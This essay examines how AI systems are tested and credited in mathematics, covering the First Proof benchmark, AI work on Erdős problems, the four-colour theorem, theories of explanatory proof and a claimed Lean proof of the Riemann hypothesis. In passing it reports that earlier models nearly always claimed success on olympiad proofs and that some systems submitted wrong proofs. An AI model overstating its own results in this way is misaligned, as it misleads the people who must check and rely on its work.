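The report on the first batch gives the example of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The proof was a major achievement, but it was possible only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented equations that describe how they change. A test that gave a solver the conjecture along with Thurston's and Hamilton's ideas would measure only Perelman's part of the work.

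A lemma gives the solver even more information, because somebody has already decided that it is worth proving and fits into a larger argument. In First Proof, the solver can also infer that a fairly short proof exists, which nobody knows about a real open problem.

Proposed questions are harder to grade than proofs because they have no answer key. Williams told Johnson that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on earth, which is a clear question but probably not an interesting one. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that a colleague of the organiser Nikhil Srivastava used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and one was really good. That rate is hard to judge without knowing how often a mathematician's own passing ideas are good. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who has no obvious reason to play down the company's models, told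 Johnson that the models were weak at understanding why they were doing what they were doing, because they had no broader research programme.

### Stronger models in October

The third batch, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems and separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. A new version of ProofCouncil, built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

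GPT-5.5 Pro had solved five in June, so OpenAI's score rose by two. With only ten problems and a different set each time, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. The improvement is more convincing because the permitted proofs were longer and the cost fell by more than two-thirds.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other results. MerLean, another harness that uses Astra, solved four problems, three fewer than Astra alone, so adding a harness doesn't always help. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

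The organisers also introduced negative marks for wrong proofs, so a system would do better to give no answer than a bad one. Anthropic's Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five proofs, whereas models in the olympiad test of spring 2025 had nearly always claimed success. Siege's restraint is useful to anyone who has to check the proofs, but it was far from perfect, since only three of the five were correct.

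Citations had improved, though the referees found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Exposition was still weak, and about a third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for it, so at least some of its correct proofs were badly written. First Proof defines exposition as whether a solution is clearly written, which is easier for a referee to judge than how much it explains.

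## The Erdős problems as a tally of solved open problems

Unlike First Proof's problems, open problems have no known human proof. Many of the open problems that AI systems have solved were posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers and died in 1996. He posed questions in papers and letters throughout his life and offered prizes for some of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars, depending on how hard or important he thought they were.

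In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting these questions on a website. Each has its own page, which marks it as open or solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), a community of professionals, students and hobbyists formed there after Bloom added a comment section in August 2025. AI companies then noticed that the list could serve as a benchmark, and people began to count how many problems AI had solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls the problems "something of a central benchmark" for AI in mathematics, though the benchmark was informal, since nobody fixed a budget, recorded the failures or decided how much human help was allowed.

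The label "open" is also weaker than it sounds. It means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. The open problems range from famous ones that experts have failed to solve for decades to ones that attracted no attention until Bloom listed them.

### Ten solutions that GPT-5 looked up

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers by other people. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and the post has since disappeared.

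According to Scientific American, the discovery began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems and it named a paper that solved it. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then found papers that solved nine more. Their account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately lists the ten as previously published solutions that GPT-5 located. Finding them was useful because mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that were already solved. But it is evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, and gives almost no information about whether it could have solved the problems.

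Others made the same mistake in good faith. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to problem 333. Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had obtained it from a language model and believed the problem was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Problem 397 turned out to be nearly the same as a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

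In January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier solution. Tao called this a milestone because the AI had worked more or less autonomously and had answered the question in the spirit Erdős intended. But he added that similar results, with similar proofs, were already in the literature. Barreto also says the argument closely follows earlier human work.

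### Seven hundred open entries

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) made the most careful early count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In one week of December 2025, they ran Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which later took part in First Proof, on all 700 problems then listed as open on the website. Its built-in checker, which works on proofs written in ordinary language, flagged 212 of the answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reviewed these and reached a definite verdict on 200.

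| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

An answer was technically correct if it was a valid argument for some reading of the question. Of the 63 answers that were, 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. In most of the other 50 cases, a technical term had more than one accepted meaning and Aletheia used the wrong one. This was partly the researchers' fault, because they hadn't given it the definitions from Bloom's site. Still, many of the misread questions had trivial answers, and mathematicians usually suspect a misreading when an open problem turns out to be trivial.

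In other cases the published question was wrong. Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. It asks for an infinite graph that needs ℵ₁ colours if joined dots must always have different colours. ℵ₁ is the smallest infinity larger than the number of whole numbers. Every finite part of the graph must also contain a large group of dots with no lines between them. Erdős wanted the graph to have only ℵ₁ dots as well, but he left this condition out of one of his papers, and the website copied that version.

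The missing condition lets a solver use a far larger graph. A second Google model used one for a stronger version of the problem. It took an enormous ordered set, made a dot for every pair (*x*, *y*) with *x* before *y*, and joined (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *z*). Any finite part of this graph contains a set of at least a quarter of its dots with no lines between them. Suppose each element of the ordered set goes into box A or box B at random, and we keep the dots whose first element is in A and whose second is in B. On average this keeps a quarter of the dots. No two of them are joined, because *y* would have to be in both boxes.

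After mathematicians repaired a different step, the proof was correct and far from trivial. But it didn't solve the problem Erdős had in mind, and much the same argument was already in a 1982 paper he coauthored. Formal verification would not have revealed either shortcoming.

Most of the 13 answers that were correct as intended were not new. In five cases, Aletheia had found the solution in the literature. In four, it seems to have independently found a solution that was already published, although it may have learned the idea during training. It was apparently the first to solve two of the remaining problems, and it solved the other two in part. The researchers at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the number kept falling as they and other experts found earlier ones. Searching for earlier solutions took longer than checking the proofs.

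Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The best of the four solutions, for problem 1051, led to a paper, though, in which mathematicians and AI systems generalised the result.

### What the public record counts

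Tao started a wiki page to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It groups contributions by how much people helped and whether similar work already existed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the entries as of 30 June 2026, when updates to the page stopped. The main categories are below.

| AI contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| Little human help, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
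| Little human help, comparable work found afterwards | 24 |
| Little human help, comparable work known beforehand | 37 |
| Significant human help | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |
| Formal version of a proof or result | 184 |

The page includes partial, incorrect and unverified results as well as full solutions, so the 57 in the first row is not a count of problems AI has solved. A problem can also appear in several rows, and it moves from the first row to the second when somebody finds an old paper. *From Solvers to Research* adds that the figures can't give a success rate, because the page doesn't record how many problems people tried.

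Tao has made the same complaint about AI mathematics in general. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quotes him as saying there were "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In a 2026 lecture, he noted that announcements often leave out the cost of a solution and how much mathematicians guided the system.

Even when researchers report how many problems they tried, the number solved can be unclear. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that an AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine were formal statements belonging to only seven problems. By their count, the agent had unambiguously solved four of the seven and had proved only a variant of another.

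### Random chains and problem 1196

Bloom has criticised the use of the whole list as a benchmark, but he thinks a few of the AI solutions are important. For Problem 1196, a hobbyist with a chatbot produced something that experts wanted to develop. Erdős posed the problem with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi. It concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. The question is whether the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all numbers *a* in the set can be much more than 1 if every number in the set is large.

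The answer is no, and the proof uses a random chain of divisors. Take the number 12. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3,

log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3.

Dividing both sides by log 12 gives three fractions that add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. From 12, the chain divides by 2 with probability 28%, by 3 with probability 44% and by 4 with probability 28%. It then repeats the process with each new number until it reaches 1. The weights come from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes.

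Every number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of the chain hitting each member therefore add up to no more than 1. If the chain starts from a suitable random point far above the set, its chance of hitting a particular large number *n* is about 1/(*n* log *n*), so the sum of these chances is the total in the problem, give or take a small error.

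Both ingredients were well known, and the new idea was to combine them for this problem. The argument also helps readers understand where the number 1 comes from: it is the total probability. Price, who dropped out of college, has said that he cannot check such proofs. But Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and other mathematicians wrote a paper with Price and Barreto, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, that takes the method beyond the original problem. By contrast, Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* reports that some of Price and Barreto's other solutions reused known techniques.

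### Points at distance one

The best-known result came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved problem 90, the unit distance problem. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid is a good arrangement to start with. In a large grid, nearly every point has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four of them lie along its row and column, and eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, these distances become 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs at distance 1. Larger grids contain distances that occur in more directions, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs is below *n*^(1 + ε) once *n* is large enough.

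OpenAI's model found arrangements that break this limit for some fixed ε, however large *n* gets. Each point of a grid can be treated as a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. How whole numbers factorise in this system explains why some distances occur in so many directions. Algebraic number theory studies richer systems of this kind, and the model used them to build sets of points with far more pairs at distance 1. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody had successfully applied these tools to the problem before.

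Most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, which also gave a streamlined human version. One of them, the Fields Medalist Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation if a person had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, then used related techniques on another of Erdős's questions, the sum-product conjecture, which says that no large set of numbers can have both few different sums and few different products. The numbers from 1 to 100, for example, have few different sums, because many pairs add up to the same total, but they have many different products. Powers of 2 have few different products but many different sums. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers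 that violate the conjecture, although the version for whole numbers remains open.

This is strong evidence that readers learned something from the proof, since they used its ideas to prove things that the model had not. The evidence about the system's own understanding is less direct. Bringing tools from a distant field to a new problem is the kind of ability that Hills's account requires, and it is hard to do by accident. But OpenAI has disclosed little about how it obtained the result, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed or how reliably the model could do something similar.

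### Bloom's 68 conjectures

In August 2026 Bloom's site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open. For a benchmark with fixed rules, Bloom chose the open problems that seemed most difficult and interesting, and Epoch AI turned them into 68 formal conjectures. He included only problems whose solution, if a person had found it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this calibre.

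Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, and has to prove or disprove it in Lean. In the first test, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. These scores may understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task in itself. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to build up the proof of a deep theorem that the written version could cite.

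The total has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's mass release of proofs that month. That count includes any solution, whether or not AI was involved.

Some of Astra's five solutions are easy to appreciate. Problem 1, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} qualify, but the second has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power *n*. Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this version more natural.

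Problem 548, from 1962, is the claim that if the dots in a graph have more than *k* − 2 lines each on average, the graph contains every possible tree (a connected graph with no loops) with *k* dots. This is obvious for *k* = 3, because if the dots average more than one line each, some dot has at least two. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, but not the general claim. Astra's proof is short, and Adamczewski and Bloom call it elegant. For every possible order of the dots, it counts how many later dots are joined to the first. Averaged over all orders, this count equals the average number of lines per dot. The proof then builds up the tree step by step to show that this average can't exceed *k* − 2 if the graph doesn't contain the tree.

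Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research. He intends his own explanations of all five as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

Many other AI proofs may never get that attention. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked, and that no human has read or will read. By contrast, Wouter van Doorn, one of the site's most active contributors, credits AI with most of the ideas in several recent papers, but studies each one, simplifies it and tries to generalise it. Van Doorn says the final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's.

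## The four-colour theorem and proofs that do not explain

In 1976, fifty years before AI systems wrote proofs that nobody would read, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to help prove the four-colour theorem, and many mathematicians were disappointed. They proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always differ, provided each country is in one piece and neighbours share a stretch of border, not just a point. Francis Guthrie had suggested this in 1852, after colouring the counties of England.

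### How the proof works

If the four-colour theorem were false, some maps would need five colours, and one of these would have the fewest countries. Every smaller map would need at most four. Appel and Haken showed that no smallest five-colour map can exist.

A smallest map that needs five colours can't contain a country with three neighbours, for example. If it did, you could take that country out, colour the rest with four colours, then put it back and give it a colour its neighbours don't use. A country with four neighbours takes more work, because the neighbours may be red, blue, green and yellow, in that order. In that case, you can follow the chains of red and green countries that lead away from the red neighbour. If none of them reaches the green neighbour, swapping red and green along these chains leaves red free for the country in the middle. If one does, it cuts the blue neighbour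 off from the yellow one, so you can instead swap blue and yellow along the chains from the blue neighbour, which leaves blue free.

A reducible configuration is a group of countries that you can always colour in this way once you have coloured the rest of the map. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) traces the idea to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a supposed proof of the theorem in 1879. Kempe knew that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours, so only the case of five neighbours remained. His argument for that case made two swaps at once, and eleven years later Percy Heawood showed that the swaps can interfere with each other.

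Nobody could repair this step, so mathematicians looked for larger reducible configurations. They needed an unavoidable set of these, meaning that every map contains at least one of them.

A small example shows how to prove that a set is unavoidable. Take a map in which every country has at least five sides and exactly three countries meet at each corner. Give each country with *k* sides a charge of 6 − *k*. Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 12. Suppose that no five-sided country borders another five-sided country or a six-sided one. Let each five-sided country, which has a charge of 1, give a fifth of it to each neighbour. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it needs six five-sided neighbours to get above zero, but then two of them would border each other. Larger countries stay below zero. So no country has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible.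 The map must therefore contain a five-sided country next to a five-sided or six-sided one.

This method is called discharging. Appel and Haken's version had 487 rules for moving charge, and they went through about 10,000 cases by hand. A computer tested the configurations for reducibility, and the published set contained 1,482 of them. Some had a ring of 14 countries around them, and such a ring has 199,291 essentially different colourings. The testing took about 1,200 hours. Appel and Haken estimated that a person would need five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

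### Doubts about correctness

When Haken presented the proof in Toronto that summer, the audience applauded politely. Some mathematicians worried that the printouts might contain a hidden error. Others accepted the result but disliked the proof.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko developed the first worry in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can check every step. Nobody can do this for the reducibility tests. We believe the results because a computer produced them, which Tymoczko compared to relying on an experiment. He thought it reasonable to accept the theorem, but only if we admit that our concept of proof has changed. In his thought experiment, Martian mathematicians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof because a brilliant colleague named Simon has always been right.

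Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how we find out whether it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. This seems right to me. A valid argument is still valid when it is too long for people to check. Tymoczko still had a point that our reasons for believing the theorem depend on machines working properly. But our reasons for believing theorems had long depended on people doing their work properly, and the mathematician Ted Swart pointed out that people, unlike computers, get tired and lose concentration.

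The part of the proof that people had checked by hand was arguably weaker than the part checked by computer. In *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas recalls that he, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour tried to verify the whole proof, soon gave up and wrote their own. Their proof, announced in *A new proof of the four-colour theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996), still used a computer but needed only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. In 2004 Georges Gonthier used the proof checker Coq to verify a formal version of about 60,000 lines, which left very little doubt that the theorem was true.

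### The complaint that remained

Formal verification did not explain why four colours are enough. The mathematician Ian Stewart had complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". An unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists, but the proof gives no reason to expect one. Gian-Carlo Rota, a mathematician and philosopher at MIT, later made the similar point that verifying a theorem proves it but may not give the reason for it, so mathematicians keep looking for one. Appel himself agreed that a clean and elegant proof would be nicer.

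The proof is easy to repair, which makes it harder to answer the complaint that it doesn't explain the theorem. Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 mistakes in 700 pages of working, mostly typing errors, and the team quickly fixed them all. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, they could replace it with others, so there were in effect thousands of possible proofs. That is reassuring about correctness, but if thousands of different lists of configurations would do, no particular configuration can be the reason the theorem is true. Something about maps must make such lists possible, and the proof doesn't identify it.

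*Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, argued that a more elegant, intelligible and convincing proof would need more use of the computer. Gonthier's work made the proof more convincing without making it much more intelligible. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), by Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, gave the letter better support. They used more than 8,200 configurations and had a computer sort through over 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods in groups.

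The earlier proofs had shown that every map has at least one place where you can simplify it, either a reducible configuration or a certain kind of short loop. Inoue and colleagues proved that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map, and that they occur even in large "flat" regions where the charges cancel out. *A Famous 174-Year-Old Math Problem Just Got Its Fastest Possible Solution* (Nield, 2026) quotes Carsten Thomassen, a member of the team, as saying that nobody had known this before. The result makes colouring much faster, since a map with ten times as many countries now takes about ten times as long to colour, instead of a hundred. The same idea may work on surfaces with holes.

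This partly answers Stewart, because finding a reducible configuration in every map is less of a coincidence if large maps contain many of them. It still doesn't give a short reason why four colours are enough. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes the theorem as one of the problems that mathematicians keep returning to after they have been solved, often hoping for a simpler argument or a deeper reason.

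### The odd numbers again

An explanatory proof shows why a theorem is true as well as that it is true. The theorem that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² has one proof that seems explanatory and another that doesn't.

The proof by induction, as before, adds the next odd number to *n*² and gets *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)².

The other proof uses the square made of L-shaped layers. In this four-by-four version, each digit shows which layer a dot belongs to:

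```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

Layer *k* has *k* − 1 dots down one side, *k* − 1 along the other and one in the corner, which makes 2*k* − 1, the *k*th odd number. After *n* layers the square has *n* rows of *n* dots.

Both proofs are correct, so a grader who checks only for correctness should give them the same mark. But the induction proof can only confirm *n*² once somebody has suggested it. The layers show where the square comes from and why the numbers go up by two, because each layer is one dot longer than the last on both sides.

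But the two proofs arguably contain the same mathematics, which the picture makes easier to see. The 2*n* in the induction step counts the dots along the two sides of the new layer, and the 1 counts the corner. A reader who notices this can see the picture in the algebra.

### What makes a proof explanatory

Mark Steiner (1978) proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a characterising property, one that distinguishes something in the theorem from related things. If you replace that thing with a relative and adjust the proof, you should get a new theorem. A grader could apply this test by asking what else the proof gives when one ingredient changes. The picture passes, because you can replace the square, which grows by a layer along two sides, with a cube, which grows by a layer over three faces. The cube's layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, with running totals of 1, 8, 27 and 64.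 But the algebra adapts too, since *n*³ + (3*n*² + 3*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)³, so the test doesn't clearly separate the two proofs.

Philip Kitcher treats explanation as unification. In his view, the best explanations belong to a small set of argument patterns that together yield as many results as possible, and the patterns must be specific enough that they couldn't prove just anything. To apply this standard, a grader would have to look beyond a single proof to what else its pattern proves, perhaps years later. Discharging, a method used in the four-colour proof, would meet the standard well, because Thomas reports that it has become a standard tool in graph theory. This seems to be a problem for Kitcher, since the four-colour proof is the usual example of a proof that doesn't explain. A defender could reply that the relevant pattern includes the list of 1,482 configurations, which has few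 other uses.

On Marc Lange's account, a proof explains a striking feature of a result if it uses a similar feature of the problem. The first n odd numbers always add up to a perfect square, and the proof that arranges them in layers explains this because the layers build a square. The four-colour theorem is striking because one small number works for every map, but its proof checks a long list of separate cases, so it doesn't explain the result in Lange's sense. His account fits both examples well. It also implies that some theorems have nothing striking to explain, so a grader shouldn't mark their proofs down for not being explanatory.

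Lange argues separately that proofs by induction generally don't explain what they prove. The usual inductive proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² starts at 1 and shows that the rule carries over from each number to the next. Somebody could instead start at 5, by checking that the first five odd numbers add up to 25, and then prove that the rule carries over from each number to the next one and to the one before. If induction explained the rule, the case of 1 would help to explain the case of 5, and the case of 5 would help to explain the case of 1, which would be circular. This argument assumes that both proofs explain equally well. Somebody who thinks of the whole numbers as built up from 1 could reasonably say that only the usual proof follows their structure.

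A sceptic would say that all this depends on the reader. Somebody who thinks in pictures will prefer the layers, while an algebraist may get more from the identity *k*² − (*k* − 1)² = 2*k* − 1, which turns the sum into a series of differences that cancel. If so, no grader can give a proof's explanatory insight a single score that holds for every reader. A tester would have to choose a group of readers and measure what they can do after reading the proof. I think this goes too far as a theory, because a proof that somebody finds unhelpful may still contain the reason, but it is good advice for testers. Philosophers disagree about what the reason consists of, but a tester can find out whether readers are able to work out the sum for cubes.

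### Thurston on progress

The mathematician William Thurston thought that his colleagues argued about the four-colour proof because they wanted to understand it, not because they doubted it. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he described the mathematician's job as finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. He noted that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise that they didn't really want the list.

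He also thought that too much emphasis on credit for theorems slows progress. His own example was the theory of foliations, which divide a space into thin layers. As a young man he proved its main results so quickly that other mathematicians left the field, partly because they expected him to finish it and partly because his papers were hard to learn from. Later, in three-dimensional geometry, he spent more time sharing his way of thinking, and many people used it to prove theorems.

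This is one person's recollection, and the fields differed in other ways. But it describes a harm that a count of solved problems would not show, since Thurston's early theorems would have earned full marks on a leaderboard even though they led other mathematicians to leave the field.

### Testing Weatherall and Wolfson's argument

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, defend a stronger claim: formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. A proof is formally correct if somebody could translate it into a formal system, as Gonthier did. It has epistemic value if it is suited to the roles that proofs play in mathematicians' work. Their argument that correctness isn't sufficient goes roughly like this:

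1. A proof has epistemic value only if it helps mathematicians to understand the structures they study.
2. A formally correct proof may establish something trivial, or something with no connection to the rest of mathematics.
3. A formally correct proof of an interesting theorem may be impossible for anybody to understand.
4. So a formally correct proof may have no epistemic value.

The second step is enough to establish a version of the conclusion. A program could prove facts such as 48,213 + 7 = 48,220 forever, and nobody would learn anything worth knowing.

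The third step is harder to accept, because it relies on the first, which makes understanding a requirement. Thomas describes a theorem by Louis Kauffman about the cross product, a way of multiplying vectors in which the position of the brackets can change the result. For any two ways of bracketing a long product, you can choose the vectors so that both give the same non-zero result. Kauffman proved this by assuming the four-colour theorem. He needed to know only that the four-colour theorem is true, so a proof of it that nobody could understand would have served just as well. Weatherall and Wolfson grant that knowing a theorem is true can be valuable in this way, yet they write that a proof no human can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians do. It would be more accurate to say that such a proof contributes knowledge but little understanding.

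In defending the claim that correctness isn't necessary, they concede that every good proof could probably be formalised, because logicians would invent a new system to accommodate any exception. But they argue that no particular formal system is essential, that mathematicians hardly ever settle disputes by formalising a proof, and that mistaken proofs can be extremely valuable. In 1900, for example, Henri Poincaré made a false claim about three-dimensional spaces. He found a counterexample in 1904, which led to the Poincaré conjecture and a century of important work.

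Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong, but Inoue and colleagues note that every correct proof since then has used his colour swaps. Heawood also salvaged enough of the argument to prove that five colours suffice. A grader who gave Kempe zero because the proof failed would have missed one of the most useful ideas in the theorem's history.

Kempe's paper was useful for its correct parts and for the gap that Heawood found in it. The false step about five-sided countries was no use to anyone who believed it. The example shows that a failed attempt can have value, but not that an incorrect proof can succeed as a proof. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that justification ultimately requires correct arguments. They locate epistemic value in the whole process of developing and criticising proofs, where errors plainly can help. This view is reasonable, but it is weaker than the claim that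 a proof need not be correct.

Weatherall and Wolfson then apply the argument to AI. Even if a system produced interesting theorems with readable proofs, they say, its text would be sterile until mathematicians engaged with it. That may be true, but it is equally true of a paper by a person that nobody reads. When mathematicians studied OpenAI's proof about unit distances, they used its ideas to prove new results, the kind of contribution that Weatherall and Wolfson value. Weatherall and Wolfson also object that an AI system would state and prove its theorems for the wrong reasons. It's hard to see why that should matter to a reader, since the layers explain the odd numbers equally well whether a teacher or a random program drew them.

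A more convincing worry is that a proof may not show that whoever produced it understands it. López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, points out that mathematicians have treated a published proof as evidence that its authors acquired the understanding needed to write it. Appel and Haken's paper was still good evidence of their understanding, because they had designed the method and could explain it, even though no person could check all the cases. Liam Price's solution to problem 1196 was not good evidence that he understood it, because he says he can't check such proofs.

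## The Riemann hypothesis proof of 17 million lines

An expert can also publish a proof without fully understanding it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released no paper, only a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines with almost no comments. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge wrote openly that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

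### What the hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number *x*, about one whole number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln *x* for every whole number from 2 to a million gives about 78,627. There are actually 78,498 primes in that range, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis says that for the primes up to *n*, the error never gets much larger than the square root of *n*, which is 1,000 for a million. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, under the hypothesis, the count stays about as close to the estimate as if each number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime.

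Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, a website that Claude wrote at Dunn's request, explains how Euler connected this sum to the primes. It equals a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(*s*) = 1/(1 − 2^−*s*) × 1/(1 − 3^−*s*) × 1/(1 − 5^−*s*) × …

The factor for 2 expands to 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/4^*s* + 1/8^*s* and so on, and the other factors expand in the same way. Multiplying them out gives the term 1/*n*^*s* exactly once for every whole number *n*, because every whole number breaks into primes in exactly one way.

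The sum has a finite value only when *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis says that all these other zeros have real part ½. Each of them adds a wave to the count of primes, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows. If *n* becomes 10,000 times larger, a wave from a zero with real part ½ becomes about 100 times higher, while a wave from a zero with real part ¾ would become about 1,000 times higher.

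Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros. Aaronson adds that AI had proved earlier in the year that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, which had most of the same consequences for number theory. The proof still turned thousands of results that assumed the hypothesis into theorems, which anyone can use without understanding the proof. But mathematicians had long hoped that a proof would also show them why the hypothesis is true.

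### What the four checks rule out

The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They answered four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had asked eight days earlier in his post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026).

The first question is whether the formal statement is the right one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that doesn't exclude zero, so it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but they might not notice a mistake that made the statement too easy to prove. They can rule out a valid proof of the wrong theorem by reading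 the statement.

This was unusually simple for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a definition that experts had vetted. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

The second question is whether the code compiles. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors, which rules out missing files and steps that Lean rejects. Code can still compile with a gap in it, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof and only gives a warning. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) therefore lists everything that the main theorems assume. The list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, so their proofs have no such gap.

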